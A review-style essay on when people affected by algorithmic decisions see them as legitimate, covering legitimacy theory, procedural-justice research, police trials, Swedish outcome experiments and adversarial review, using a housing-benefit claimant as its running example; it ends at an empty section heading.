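# When people affected by AI decisions accept the procedures that oversee them

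## What perceived legitimacy is and how it is measured

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use algorithms to make or shape decisions about people. Some of those people regard the decisions as rightful even when they go against them, while others regard them as impositions, sometimes even when they are correct. Social scientists use the term perceived legitimacy for the belief, among people subject to a power, that whoever holds it uses it rightfully. They have studied it for decades in courts, police forces and workplaces, and have more recently turned to algorithms and the arrangements for checking them.

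Oversight procedures are arrangements for checking, questioning or correcting AI decisions. Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit, and the office turns her down after a program compares her income, rent and household with past cases and gives her a low score. The office might explain the refusal in its letter. A caseworker with the power to override the score might review it before the letter goes out. She might have a right to appeal, on paper or at a hearing, where an advocate might argue for her against someone defending the office before a neutral referee decides. An outside firm might have examined and certified the program the year before. Researchers sometimes study several of these procedures at once. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) covers explanations, human oversight and contestability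 (the possibility of challenging a decision).

The woman is the affected person. A neighbour who hears her story is an onlooker, and the people a pollster phones about "AI in government" are the general public. Much of the evidence comes from these other two groups, whose views may differ from hers. The question is which procedures lead her to regard the refusal as rightful, and whether they do so only because she comes to believe that the office makes few mistakes.

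### Believed to be rightful, and rightful

The idea of legitimacy as a belief goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. For Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). He thought this faith was worth studying because it creates a more stable order than self-interest or habit does.

Power is normatively legitimate if it is in fact rightful, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers disagree about what makes it rightful. Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified when people better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. On that view, justification depends heavily on accuracy. Philip Pettit held that a state that imposes a social order in the wrong way is illegitimate even if the order is just. Whether procedure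 matters beyond accuracy is therefore a philosophical question as well as a psychological one, and answering one doesn't settle the other.

The political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's definition had done great harm. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he argued that a power relation is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. In Britain, for example, election results drifted away from the parties' shares of the vote while the public went on believing in representation, and Beetham thought the electoral system's legitimacy weakened before people publicly acknowledged it. He proposed three criteria: the power conforms to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and the ruled have done something that expresses consent. For the housing claimant, this would mean asking whether the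 law lets the office automate, whether she and the officials share a principle that supports the scoring rules, such as giving help according to need, and whether claimants have ever done anything that counts as agreeing to those rules.

Beetham also warned against judging whether power is legitimate by asking people if they think it is. Experiments on AI decisions do roughly that. They therefore can't establish whether the welfare office deserves obedience, but it is hard to see how else a researcher could learn which procedures change what claimants think. The results show only what people think, and a good publicity campaign might produce the same opinion as a good appeal system.

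Recent writing on AI tends to blur this distinction. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) claims to follow Beetham in defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful, but this is close to the definition Beetham was attacking. The error does not undermine Abiri's main point, which is that good performance did not bring social media companies recognition as legitimate. They greatly widened people's access to speech and information, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) draw a related distinction between the fairness of automated decisions, which has an extensive literature, and the legitimacy of those who control the systems.

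### Trust, fairness and acceptance

Perceived legitimacy also differs from three attitudes that researchers often measure in its place. Trust is, roughly, a readiness to rely on someone or something. Fairness is a judgement about the decision or how the decider reached it. Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, even an unfavourable one. The claimant could accept the refusal because an appeal would take months, while still thinking it a disgrace. She could think the refusal unfair but believe that the office had the right to make it. Or she could trust the program to be accurate but object to a program making the decision at all.

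Studies do not consistently separate legitimacy, fairness, trust and acceptance. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, a 2025 study of courts, defines legitimacy as the perceived fairness of authorities, organisations and social norms, which merges the two concepts. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) has separate scales for fairness, objectivity, trust and support, but its trust item draws on willingness to be subjected to a decision-maker, which is close to acceptance. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions are associated with worse reactions. Because they grouped justice, fairness, trust and trustworthiness together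 as reactions to the system, the result is firm evidence of the general direction but poor evidence of which attitude changed. Esch et al. (2025) instead asked separately about fairness, trust and acceptance of an AI system's allocation decisions.

The meaning of "acceptance" also varies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 works on public attitudes to AI, treats acceptance as a behavioural willingness to use AI. That suits a customer choosing a chatbot, but not a benefit claimant, who isn't choosing to use anything.

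Fairness itself comes in four kinds, which researchers borrowed from the study of workplaces. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study of job applicants, lists what people judge: processes, outcomes, interactions and justifications. In the housing case:

- Distributive fairness concerns what people get. Did the benefit go to those who should have it, by need, merit or equal shares?
- Procedural fairness concerns how the office decided. Did it apply the same rules to everyone, and can it correct a mistake? Research on courts and police usually calls this procedural justice.
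- Informational fairness concerns the explanation: whether it was adequate and honest.
- Interpersonal fairness concerns respect, for instance whether the office treated her as a person or as a nuisance.

These all differ from the kind of fairness computer scientists usually measure. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with formal criteria such as demographic parity, which requires a system to give favourable outcomes at equal rates across groups. An office could meet that criterion exactly, and the claimant, who sees her letter but not the statistics, could still think it had wronged her.

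The perceived fairness of a process and that of its outcomes also have different consequences. In a survey on algorithmic university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students who thought the process was fair were less inclined to leave the university, while their view of the outcomes had no such effect. Only the perceived fairness of the outcomes affected the university's reputation, a difference that a single question about "fairness" would have hidden.

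### Independently of accuracy

Suppose the office introduces an appeal and claimants come to see its decisions as more legitimate. They might reason that appeals catch errors, so a decision that stands is more likely to be right. Or they might value the appeal for another reason, such as the chance to be heard or a sense that the office is not biased. The procedure affects perceived legitimacy independently of accuracy only in the second case. Accuracy here means perceived accuracy, since claimants rarely know the actual error rate.

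The usual way to separate the two routes is mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on perceived accuracy × effect of perceived accuracy on legitimacy)

In an example with invented numbers, researchers randomly give half of a group of claimants a right to appeal. All the claimants then rate the legitimacy of the decision from 1 to 7, and how accurate they think the decisions are. Average legitimacy is 3.5 without the appeal and 4.3 with it, a total effect of 0.8. The appeal also raises perceived accuracy by 0.5 points. Among people under the same procedure, each extra point of perceived accuracy is associated with 0.6 more points of legitimacy. Perceived accuracy therefore accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points of the total effect. The remaining 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points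 are the direct effect, so five-eighths of the gain in legitimacy does not come from expecting fewer errors.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.6. The appeal was assigned at random, so the 0.8 total effect and the 0.5 rise in perceived accuracy are sound causal estimates. The 0.6 is less certain because perceived accuracy was not randomly assigned. People with a general confidence in government may rate everything highly, which would make 0.6 too high. If the true figure were 0.2, the accuracy route would fall to 0.1 and the direct effect would rise to 0.7. Careless answers to the accuracy question have the opposite effect, making the link look weaker than it is. If the true figure were 1.0, the accuracy route would account for 0.5 and the direct effect for only 0.3.

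The split requires several assumptions. No unmeasured factor may affect both perceived accuracy and legitimacy, including one that the appeal itself creates. For example, if having an appeal makes people feel respected, and feeling respected makes them rate the office higher on everything, the split will be wrong. Perceived accuracy may influence legitimacy, but not the reverse. The accuracy question must measure perceived accuracy well. In this simple form, the split also requires that an extra point of perceived accuracy raise legitimacy by the same amount with or without the appeal.

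The results also depend on which accuracy the researcher asks about. An appeal makes the final answer more likely to be right without improving the program's first answer. A questionnaire on "how accurate the algorithm is" could miss people's belief in that benefit entirely. The direct effect is whatever remains after subtracting the effect of the beliefs that were measured. It would therefore include the effect of the missed belief, which would look like a preference for procedure.

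Researchers can also use a different mediating variable. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) studies junior high school students and models how who makes a decision affects acceptance through perceived fairness. Such a model can show that perceived fairness matters to acceptance, but not whether students found one decision-maker fairer because they expected fewer mistakes.

### Vignettes and conjoint experiments

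Much of the experimental evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read and rate short descriptions of invented cases whose details the researcher varies at random. For example, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) used vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, in four versions that differed in how much of the decision the government left to the machine and how far humans took part. Because chance determines who reads which version, a difference in average ratings is an effect of the version.

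Each version of a procedure usually combines several features. "A caseworker reviews the decision", for example, involves a human, a second look, some delay and perhaps the hope of mercy. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, point out that classical survey experiments cannot identify which of these components influences respondents. They propose using conjoint experiments, which have a longer history in market research. Respondents choose between or rate profiles made up of several features, each of which varies at random.

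Respondents might compare pairs of benefit systems that differ in whether claimants can appeal, whether a caseworker checks the score, who audits the program, and how often it errs, then pick the system they would rather have decide their claim. The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a system when that feature switches from one level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other features. If respondents choose 58 per cent of the systems with an appeal and 42 per cent of those without (invented numbers), the effect of the appeal is 16 percentage points.

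The 16 is an average, and it may change if the profiles include a different set of other features. It could also come from a mild preference that nearly everyone shares or from a minority who care about nothing else. Respondents can prefer a system without judging it rightful, so it matters what the researcher asks them to do with the profiles.

The design does, however, help separate procedure from accuracy. When every profile states an error rate, and the researcher varies that rate independently of the appeal, respondents have less reason to infer accuracy from the appeal. They may still disbelieve the stated rate, or assume that the appeal would catch the remaining errors.

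The chief weakness of both methods is that most respondents only imagine being affected, for example by reading that an office has refused them housing benefit. This may well exaggerate the importance of procedure, because respondents don't actually lose anything and the text tells them about the appeal or the audit, whereas a real claimant might never learn that an audit took place. It could also understate the importance of procedure, since being ignored by an official is worse to live through than to read about. Vignettes alone can't show in which direction the results are biased. Research on how people use AI advice has similar limitations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and that about a third used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

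### How much the measures vary

In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the best-known survey of this research, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) examined 39 empirical studies. Seven measured perceived fairness with a single question like "how fair did you perceive the decision?". Sixteen adapted scales earlier researchers had written for human decisions. Three inferred perceived fairness from which algorithm people preferred. No validated scale existed for the perceived fairness of algorithmic decisions.

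Researchers also used the same labels for different things. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" for whether a program should be allowed to use a given piece of information, such as a defendant's race, while social scientists used it for consistency and the possibility of revising a decision. Starke and colleagues themselves describe interpersonal fairness in algorithms as respecting privacy and leaving out protected data, whereas workplace researchers meant respectful treatment. Given this variety, it is unsurprising that findings conflict. One study in the review found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust, while several others found that fairness raises trust.

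A single fairness question also lets respondents decide what fairness means, so two people who give the same rating may have judged different things. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (2024) asked people to rate vignettes about AI decisions and explain their ratings in their own words. Their explanations fell under 23 codes, covering the human side of the decision, the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of the tools.

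The version of the review that Starke and colleagues published in 2022 covers 58 studies, and the evidence still came almost exclusively from Western democracies. The 2025 review by Biały and colleagues covers 251 works, which use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appears more than a hundred times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about trust. Nearly 60 per cent of the works rely on surveys and 12.4 per cent on survey experiments. Only 18 deal with automated decision-making as such, against 99 on AI in general, so most of what researchers know about attitudes to AI comes from people who were not considering a particular decision.

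## Why fair treatment makes people accept decisions they dislike

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to explain why people often accept decisions that judges, police officers or managers make against them. People usually take a bad result better, and think better of whoever decided, if they consider the process fair. There are two main explanations. On the instrumental account, people want a say because they expect it to bring them better results. On the relational account, people want fair treatment because it shows that the authority regards them as full members of the community. The difference matters when an AI program handles a housing claim, because the program might improve the claimant's chances but can hardly regard her as a member of the community.

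### Influence over the result

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed the instrumental account in the 1970s, while comparing trial procedures. They distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, from decision control, which is influence over the decision itself. The claimant has process control if she can submit her payslips or point out that the program counted the income of a lodger who has since moved out. She would have decision control if the office needed her agreement. People who hand a dispute to a third party give up most of their decision control. Thibaut and Walker thought these people valued process control because it was the best remaining way to get a good result.

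A good result here means a favourable one, which isn't always accurate. A claimant who qualifies for the benefit gains from accuracy, but one who doesn't qualify gains more from a procedure in which a sympathetic story can win her an exception. Evidence that people value influence therefore doesn't show that they value accuracy.

The instrumental account also covers later decisions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, point out that people can accept a loss if they are optimistic about future decisions, and that they tend to expect procedures to last. If the office lets claimants submit evidence and applies its rules consistently, a claimant who loses this year can expect a better result when her income falls, and can roughly predict when she will qualify. She could therefore value even an appeal she lost, for purely self-interested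 reasons.

### Standing in the group

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler set out the relational account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People care about belonging to groups and about their position in them. They can't observe that position directly, so they infer it from how the group's authorities treat them. A caseworker who reads a claimant's letter and answers its points treats her as a resident whose problems deserve attention, even when rejecting her claim. Ignoring the letter would insult her, and approving the claim wouldn't entirely remove the insult.

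Tyler's later work on courts and police settled on four elements of fair treatment:

- Voice: people can state their case before the authority decides.
- Neutrality: the authority applies the same rules to everyone, relies on facts and shows no bias.
- Respect: it treats people politely and takes their rights seriously.
- Trustworthy motives: it seems to be trying to do right by the people it decides about.

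The psychologist Gerald Leventhal had already proposed a longer list. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe his view, people judge a procedure fair when those who run it apply it consistently, set aside their own interests, use accurate information, allow for correction, represent the interests of everyone concerned, and follow moral and ethical standards. Later researchers added two interpersonal elements: a clear and adequate explanation, and treatment with dignity.

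Leventhal's six criteria include accurate information and the chance to correct mistakes, both of which help an authority get the answer right. By his criteria, making few errors is part of what makes a procedure fair. A questionnaire that averages all six into one score therefore can't show whether people value procedure for any reason other than accuracy. Tyler's elements come closer to excluding accuracy, although one of them, neutrality, includes relying on facts.

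### Speaking after the decision

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that could distinguish between the two accounts. An experimenter set a work goal for each of 179 undergraduates. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no chance to give it. If people value voice only for its influence, the students who spoke afterwards should have found the procedure no fairer than those who never spoke.

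Students who spoke only after the goal was set found the procedure fairer than students who did not speak at all. Those who spoke beforehand found it fairer still, so influence mattered too. In a mediation analysis, the students' sense of control over the goal likewise accounted for some of the benefit of voice, but not all of it. Students also received either relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, and relevant information raised perceived fairness as well.

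A comment made after the decision can't have made that decision more accurate, so this experiment is some of the best evidence that voice has a value apart from accuracy. But the students may have taken the invitation to speak as a sign that the experimenter was conscientious and had probably already chosen a sensible goal, so perceived accuracy could still explain part of the effect. The mediation analysis wouldn't detect this, because it tested control, not perceived accuracy. A goal for a laboratory task also matters far less than next month's rent. And a student who talks to an attentive experimenter has more reason to feel heard than a claimant who fills in a comment box.

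*Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about how a company sets budgets, had a different result. Voice was linked to perceived fairness through the workers' sense of control, and the survey could not confirm a separate benefit from self-expression. This is weaker evidence than the 1990 experiment. People who get to speak at work usually also have influence, so it is hard to separate the two in a survey, and one with 157 respondents could easily miss a modest effect.

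### Procedure matters most when the news is bad

The claimant who gets her money may never think about how the office decided. Brockner and Wiesenfeld looked at this difference across 45 independent samples, which included litigants, job applicants, bank staff and students. The usual pattern was an interaction, meaning that the effect of procedure depended on the outcome:

| | Unfavourable outcome | Favourable outcome |
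|---|---|---|
| **Process seems unfair** | Very negative reaction | Fairly positive reaction |
| **Process seems fair** | Much milder reaction | Positive reaction |

People who lost reacted badly mainly when they also thought the process was unfair, while people who won reacted much the same whether or not they thought it was fair.

*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (Brockner et al., 1994) reports three studies of layoffs, covering people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and workers who knew they would soon have to leave. People who thought the employer had handled the layoffs unfairly reacted worse the more severe the consequences were, but severity made no difference to the reactions of those who thought the employer had been fair. However, two of the three studies measured fairness by whether the employer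 gave advance notice. Notice is considerate, but it also gives people time to find another job, so the result fits both the relational and the instrumental accounts.

An experiment by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, separates the elements better. Greenberg had 102 students do clerical work and paid some of them less than their performance deserved. He separately varied how valid the method of measuring their performance was and how sensitively the experimenter treated them, then measured how much money they stole. Students stole the most when unfair pay came with an invalid method or an insensitive experimenter. The experimenter's manner made a difference even though, unlike the method, it had no direct bearing on accuracy. Theft is also more persuasive evidence than a rating on a scale, because students may choose a rating to be polite to the researcher.

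Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss several explanations of the interaction, all based on the idea that people look for reasons when news is bad or unexpected. In Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better result and see no justification for the one they got. A claimant whose letter went missing can easily picture the office approving her claim. She would find that harder if the caseworker had read everything and applied the usual rules. This explanation depends partly on accuracy, since a good procedure makes the result look justified. In the self-interest explanation, a loser needs to know whether future decisions will go better. In the relational explanation, a loser wonders whether the authority looks down on her. The table is consistent with all three explanations.

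The pattern is common, but its size is uncertain. Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different things, from organisational commitment to theft. In many of the field studies, people rated both the fairness of the process and their own reaction, so disappointment could have lowered both ratings. Several studies found no interaction between fairness and outcome, and a few found the reverse. The main exception concerned people's opinions of themselves. In a study of 69 students who had just received exam results, self-esteem depended more on the outcome when students thought the grading procedure was fair. Students who think the grading was unfair can blame the examiner for a poor result. Similarly, a claimant who is refused through a fair procedure could think better of the office but worse of herself.

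Brockner and Wiesenfeld also cite findings that satisfaction with a decision depends more on the fairness of the outcome, while opinions of the institution depend more on the fairness of the procedure. Perceived legitimacy is an opinion of the institution. So even if the office cannot make the claimant content with a refusal, it may still be able to affect whether she thinks it had the right to refuse.

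### The case against a causal effect

Tyler (2015) argues that perceived legitimacy affects whether people obey the law and cooperate with the authorities at least as much as fear of punishment does, and that procedural justice is central to building that legitimacy. Police forces in several countries have trained officers accordingly.

In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accept that people who report fair treatment also tend to see authorities as more legitimate and to report more compliance, but they see little evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly would raise legitimacy and thereby compliance. People's existing attitudes could instead shape how they remember their treatment. A person who already respects the police may remember a traffic stop as polite, while someone who breaks the law and resents the police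 may remember the same stop as harassment. Thacher similarly argues in *The limits of procedural justice* that, after three decades of research, the association is convincing but there is little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly substantially improve cooperation.

Nagin and Telep object to more than the shortage of randomised experiments. They argue that people form their ideas of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbourhood and family, and that one or two encounters add little. If they are right, a courteous letter from the housing office can't do much to change the view of a claimant whose parents taught her to expect nothing from it. They still think fair treatment has social value, whatever its effect on crime rates. They also mainly dispute the last step of the argument, that legitimacy leads people to obey the law. Whether the claimant regards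 the refusal of her claim as rightful depends only on the earlier steps.

### Two trials at the roadside

Police in Queensland, Australia, carried out the first randomised field trial of these ideas. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to the usual routine or to a script that covered all four of Tyler's elements. In a usual stop, which took about 30 seconds, the officer breath-tested the driver and, if the test was negative, sent the driver on. Officers with the script greeted drivers, explained the operation, invited questions, handed out a newsletter, and thanked drivers for something they were doing right, such as wearing a seatbelt.

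Drivers who got the script were 1.24 times as likely as the control group to say their views on drink-driving had changed. They also scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on satisfaction with the police and 0.07 higher on reported compliance. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average driver in the script group was more satisfied than about 57 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the script had no effect. These effects are small, but the script was also a small change, making a brief roadside conversation friendlier. Only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the survey. The US Department of Justice rates the programme as promising in CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*.

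The attempt to repeat the result in Scotland failed. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes the trial, which involved all 20 of the country's road policing units during a Christmas road safety campaign. The researchers matched the units in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to use the new approach. Officers had objected to a fixed script, so they received a list of key messages to work into their conversations and a leaflet for drivers. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change.

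Drivers' ratings of how fairly officers had treated them, and their satisfaction with the stop, improved in the control units but not in the units with the new approach. General trust in the police and perceived legitimacy did not change significantly. The difference in ratings was significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent, and drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6 per cent). The results are weak evidence that the leaflets did harm, and they give no sign that the leaflets helped.

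The two trials differed in ways that could explain the results. The Queensland stop was so abrupt that almost any conversation would have improved it. Scottish officers already explained why they had stopped a driver and tried to build rapport, so the key messages added little. At least 80 per cent of the Scottish respondents answered positively on every question about the encounter, which left little room for improvement. In *Where did it all go wrong?*, MacQueen and Bradford (2017) later attributed the Scottish result partly to failures in carrying out the experiment. Their slides on *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial* also mention police culture and how fairly the police organisation treated its officers.

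Both trials are also limited because most of the drivers lost only a little time. Passing a breath test is a favourable decision, and under Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, procedure should matter least to people who receive one. The small effect in Queensland and the lack of any benefit in Scotland are therefore weak evidence about how a claimant would respond to fair treatment after losing her housing benefit. A trial among people who had received a fine or a refusal would test the theory on those for whom it predicts the largest effect.

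### When the outcome outweighs the procedure

In 2016, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported 27 experiments in Sweden that tested how people respond when a decision goes against them. Eighteen used vignettes, such as one about whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, the equivalent of $290 on average, to either give to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The researchers first asked which result each person preferred. They then randomly varied how the decision was made, and asked how fair the process was and how willing people were to accept the decision.

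Their first experiment shows how a procedure can succeed on fairness and still do little for acceptance. They asked 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station to imagine that either citizens in a referendum or expert administrators had decided on the ban. With fairness ratings scaled from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a full step in perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance. Getting one's preferred result also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, and raised acceptance directly as well. The total effects on acceptance were:

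procedure: (0.285 × 0.378) − 0.011 = 0.097

outcome: (0.196 × 0.378) + 0.323 = 0.397

The outcome therefore had about four times the effect of the procedure. Part of the outcome's effect came through perceived fairness, since a favourable outcome made the process seem fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments. This is a serious problem for surveys in which fairness ratings predict acceptance, because both may simply reflect whether people got what they wanted.

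The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome as about twice as powerful, which is cautious, because even in those seven experiments its effect was between 1.8 and 5.7 times that of the procedure. They then repeated the test on a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, using a proposed local ban on begging. Respondents saw a referendum as fairer than a council vote, but it didn't significantly increase acceptance.

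Two of the school experiments tested elements of Tyler's account, voice and neutrality. In the first, an expert decided what to do with the money, and only some students could discuss the options beforehand. Voice raised perceived fairness but had almost no effect on acceptance (0.015), although with 118 students the estimate is imprecise. In the second, the experimenters made some classes vote again to favour the side that had lost. Acceptance was 0.135 higher among students whose experimenters stayed neutral, while getting the result they wanted raised it by 0.249. The neutrality effect was the only significant one among the 12 experiments that compared better and worse versions of the same procedure. Neutrality may well matter more than voice, or people may notice cheating more readily than a missing discussion.

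Other researchers have found similarly strong effects of the outcome. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports survey experiments in which people found decisions much more acceptable when they got their way. In *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, Robinson and Evans (2025) tested whether fair wording helps when nobody meets the decider. Participants watched a video of a police chase or of a protest outside an abortion clinic, then read an invented court opinion favoring one side. Some opinions weighed both sides evenly and acknowledged their interests, while others were one-sided. Agreeing with the result affected perceived fairness four times as much as fair wording did in the first experiment and ten times as much in the second. Fair wording had no effect on the perceived legitimacy of courts.

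### What the defenders can answer

The comparison between outcome and procedure is uneven. Esaiasson and colleagues compared the effect of winning rather than losing, which is as large as an outcome effect can be, with the effect of switching between two respectable and familiar democratic procedures, a referendum and a council vote. The gap between the two effects would probably narrow if one group faced a council that took bribes. The housing office also has to refuse some claims, so it needs to know how much a better procedure helps with the people it refuses, even if money would help more.

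The Swedish figures also average over winners and losers. If procedure matters mostly to losers, the average will understate its effect on them. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support* uses the Swedish design to test for this interaction, but measures support for the political authorities instead of acceptance of a decision. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to policies that affect many people at once. They leave open whether procedure matters more when an official decides about one person, and whether fair procedures build trust in an authority over the long run. Both questions are closer to the claimant's situation than a ban on religious symbols is.

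Robinson and Evans chose cases on which Americans were bitterly divided, and their participants were observing other people's disputes. They measured legitimacy as general support for courts, which a single judicial opinion could hardly change. A claimant reading the explanation for her own refusal might pay more attention to its tone, but she would also have more reason to resent the outcome. Studying onlookers could therefore have biased the findings in either direction.

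Researchers have also used experiments to respond to the objection that cause and effect are reversed. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, put an experimental vignette in a survey that followed the same people over time, which lets researchers compare the effect of the treatment people read about with the effect of the attitudes they already held. In a doctoral thesis, Posch applied causal mediation methods from epidemiology to the Scottish trial and several online experiments, and concluded that perceived procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects legitimacy. The Scottish trial can support that conclusion even though the leaflets failed, because drivers who felt unfairly treated could still think less of the police. But the trial didn't randomly assign perceived fairness, so the conclusion depends on the same strong assumptions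 as any mediation analysis.

Training can change how police officers behave. Canales (2025), in *Shaping police officer mindsets and behaviors*, reports a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, in which training in procedural justice improved their perceptions of policing and their conduct in the field. Nagin and Telep had already called the evidence on officers' attitudes encouraging.

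Together, the experiments make it fairly certain that procedures affect how fair a process seems, and quite likely that fair treatment softens reactions to a loss. The thefts in Greenberg's study and the responses of students who spoke too late to change the decision are hard to explain by accuracy alone. The evidence that a single fair encounter changes anyone's view of an institution is much weaker.

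### What a program could supply

A program can meet some of these standards more easily than an official can. It can apply the same rule every time it is given the same facts, and it has no relatives among the applicants to favor. It can use accurate information if the office supplies it, and recalculate when a claimant corrects her income. Consistency and freedom from self-interest are among Leventhal's criteria, and neutrality had the clearest effect in the Swedish comparisons of good and bad procedure. But claimants have to believe the program is neutral. They can see a caseworker treat the person ahead of them in the queue the same way, but they can't see how a program scores other people, and they may suspect that its designers built in a bias.

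A program can provide some of the benefits of voice. If it takes account of what a claimant writes about her lodger, she has process control in Thibaut and Walker's sense, which would satisfy the instrumental account. A language model can do this by reading her letter and responding to each point, but a scoring formula with ten fixed inputs can't. A program may not provide the benefit of speaking after the decision, because Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students were talking to a person. A claimant who tells a program that its refusal has hurt her may feel that nobody has heard her, however sympathetic the reply.

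Respect is harder to classify. The Queensland script was short and fixed, and a machine could deliver nearly all of it. If drivers responded to the greeting and explanation rather than to the person delivering them, a well-written message might have the same small effect. On the relational account, though, an official's courtesy is evidence of a person's standing because the official acts for the community and could have been rude. A program that is polite to everyone by default gives a claimant little information about her standing. She might learn more from what the office spent on making the form usable, or from how quickly it corrected a mistake.

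Of the elements of fair treatment, trustworthy motives seem to depend most on people. The claimant can ask why officials chose the program, whether they wanted to pay the right people faster or to cut the budget, and whether any of them would step in if it went wrong. The claimant can't learn any of this from a friendly interface. MacQueen and Bradford concluded from their research in Scotland that it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it. A claimant who distrusts the housing office will probably distrust the program it bought.

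## Review by opposing sides

A city could have two sides argue over a refusal instead of asking one official to check it. In an adversarial procedure, opposing sides gather evidence and present their cases, and a neutral party decides. The housing claimant's advocate would look for evidence that helps her, someone from the office would defend the program's score, and each could question the other's witnesses. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decider or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence and asks most of the questions. The neutral party has decision control in both procedures, but the parties keep most of the process control in an adversarial procedure and give up most of it in an inquisitorial one.

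Courts in the United States and England are closer to the adversarial model, and most courts in continental Europe are closer to the inquisitorial one. Computer scientists have developed an adversarial procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Research on courts gives some reason to think that a claimant would find adversarial review fairer even if she expected it to make more mistakes. But part of the appeal of adversarial review is having one's own advocate, and in an AI debate the claimant usually controls neither side.

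### Truth and justice

In 1978, Thibaut and Walker published a theory about which procedures suit which disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that the theory sorts disputes by what the parties want. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone gains from finding the correct answer, as scientists ideally do when they disagree about a measurement. In a "conflict of interest", one side's gain is the other's loss, and the parties will never agree that any one solution is correct. Thibaut and Walker put nearly all legal disputes in the second group, including disputes over who committed a crime, because the prosecutor and the defendant want incompatible results.

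Thibaut and Walker thought inquisitorial procedures were better at finding the truth, because a single investigator can follow one plan for what to look for and has no reason to hide anything. They thought adversarial procedures were better at producing justice, by which they meant a fair result reached in a fair way. The parties know their own circumstances in detail and can present them in context. Their evidence will be one-sided, but they are more likely to think the decider has treated them fairly. Thibaut and Walker therefore recommended inquisitorial procedures for scientific questions and adversarial ones for legal disputes, with two separate stages for the rare dispute that involves both.

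The housing claim has elements of each. Whether the lodger has moved out is a question of fact, but the claimant and the office have opposing interests in the answer. Thibaut and Walker would probably have given her an adversarial hearing. In a 1977 review of their book *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel note that Thibaut and Walker recommended such hearings for disputes over federal disability benefits.

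If the theory is right, people would accept adversarial review even though it is worse at finding the truth, which makes it a clear example of people accepting a procedure for reasons other than accuracy.

### What partisans do to the evidence

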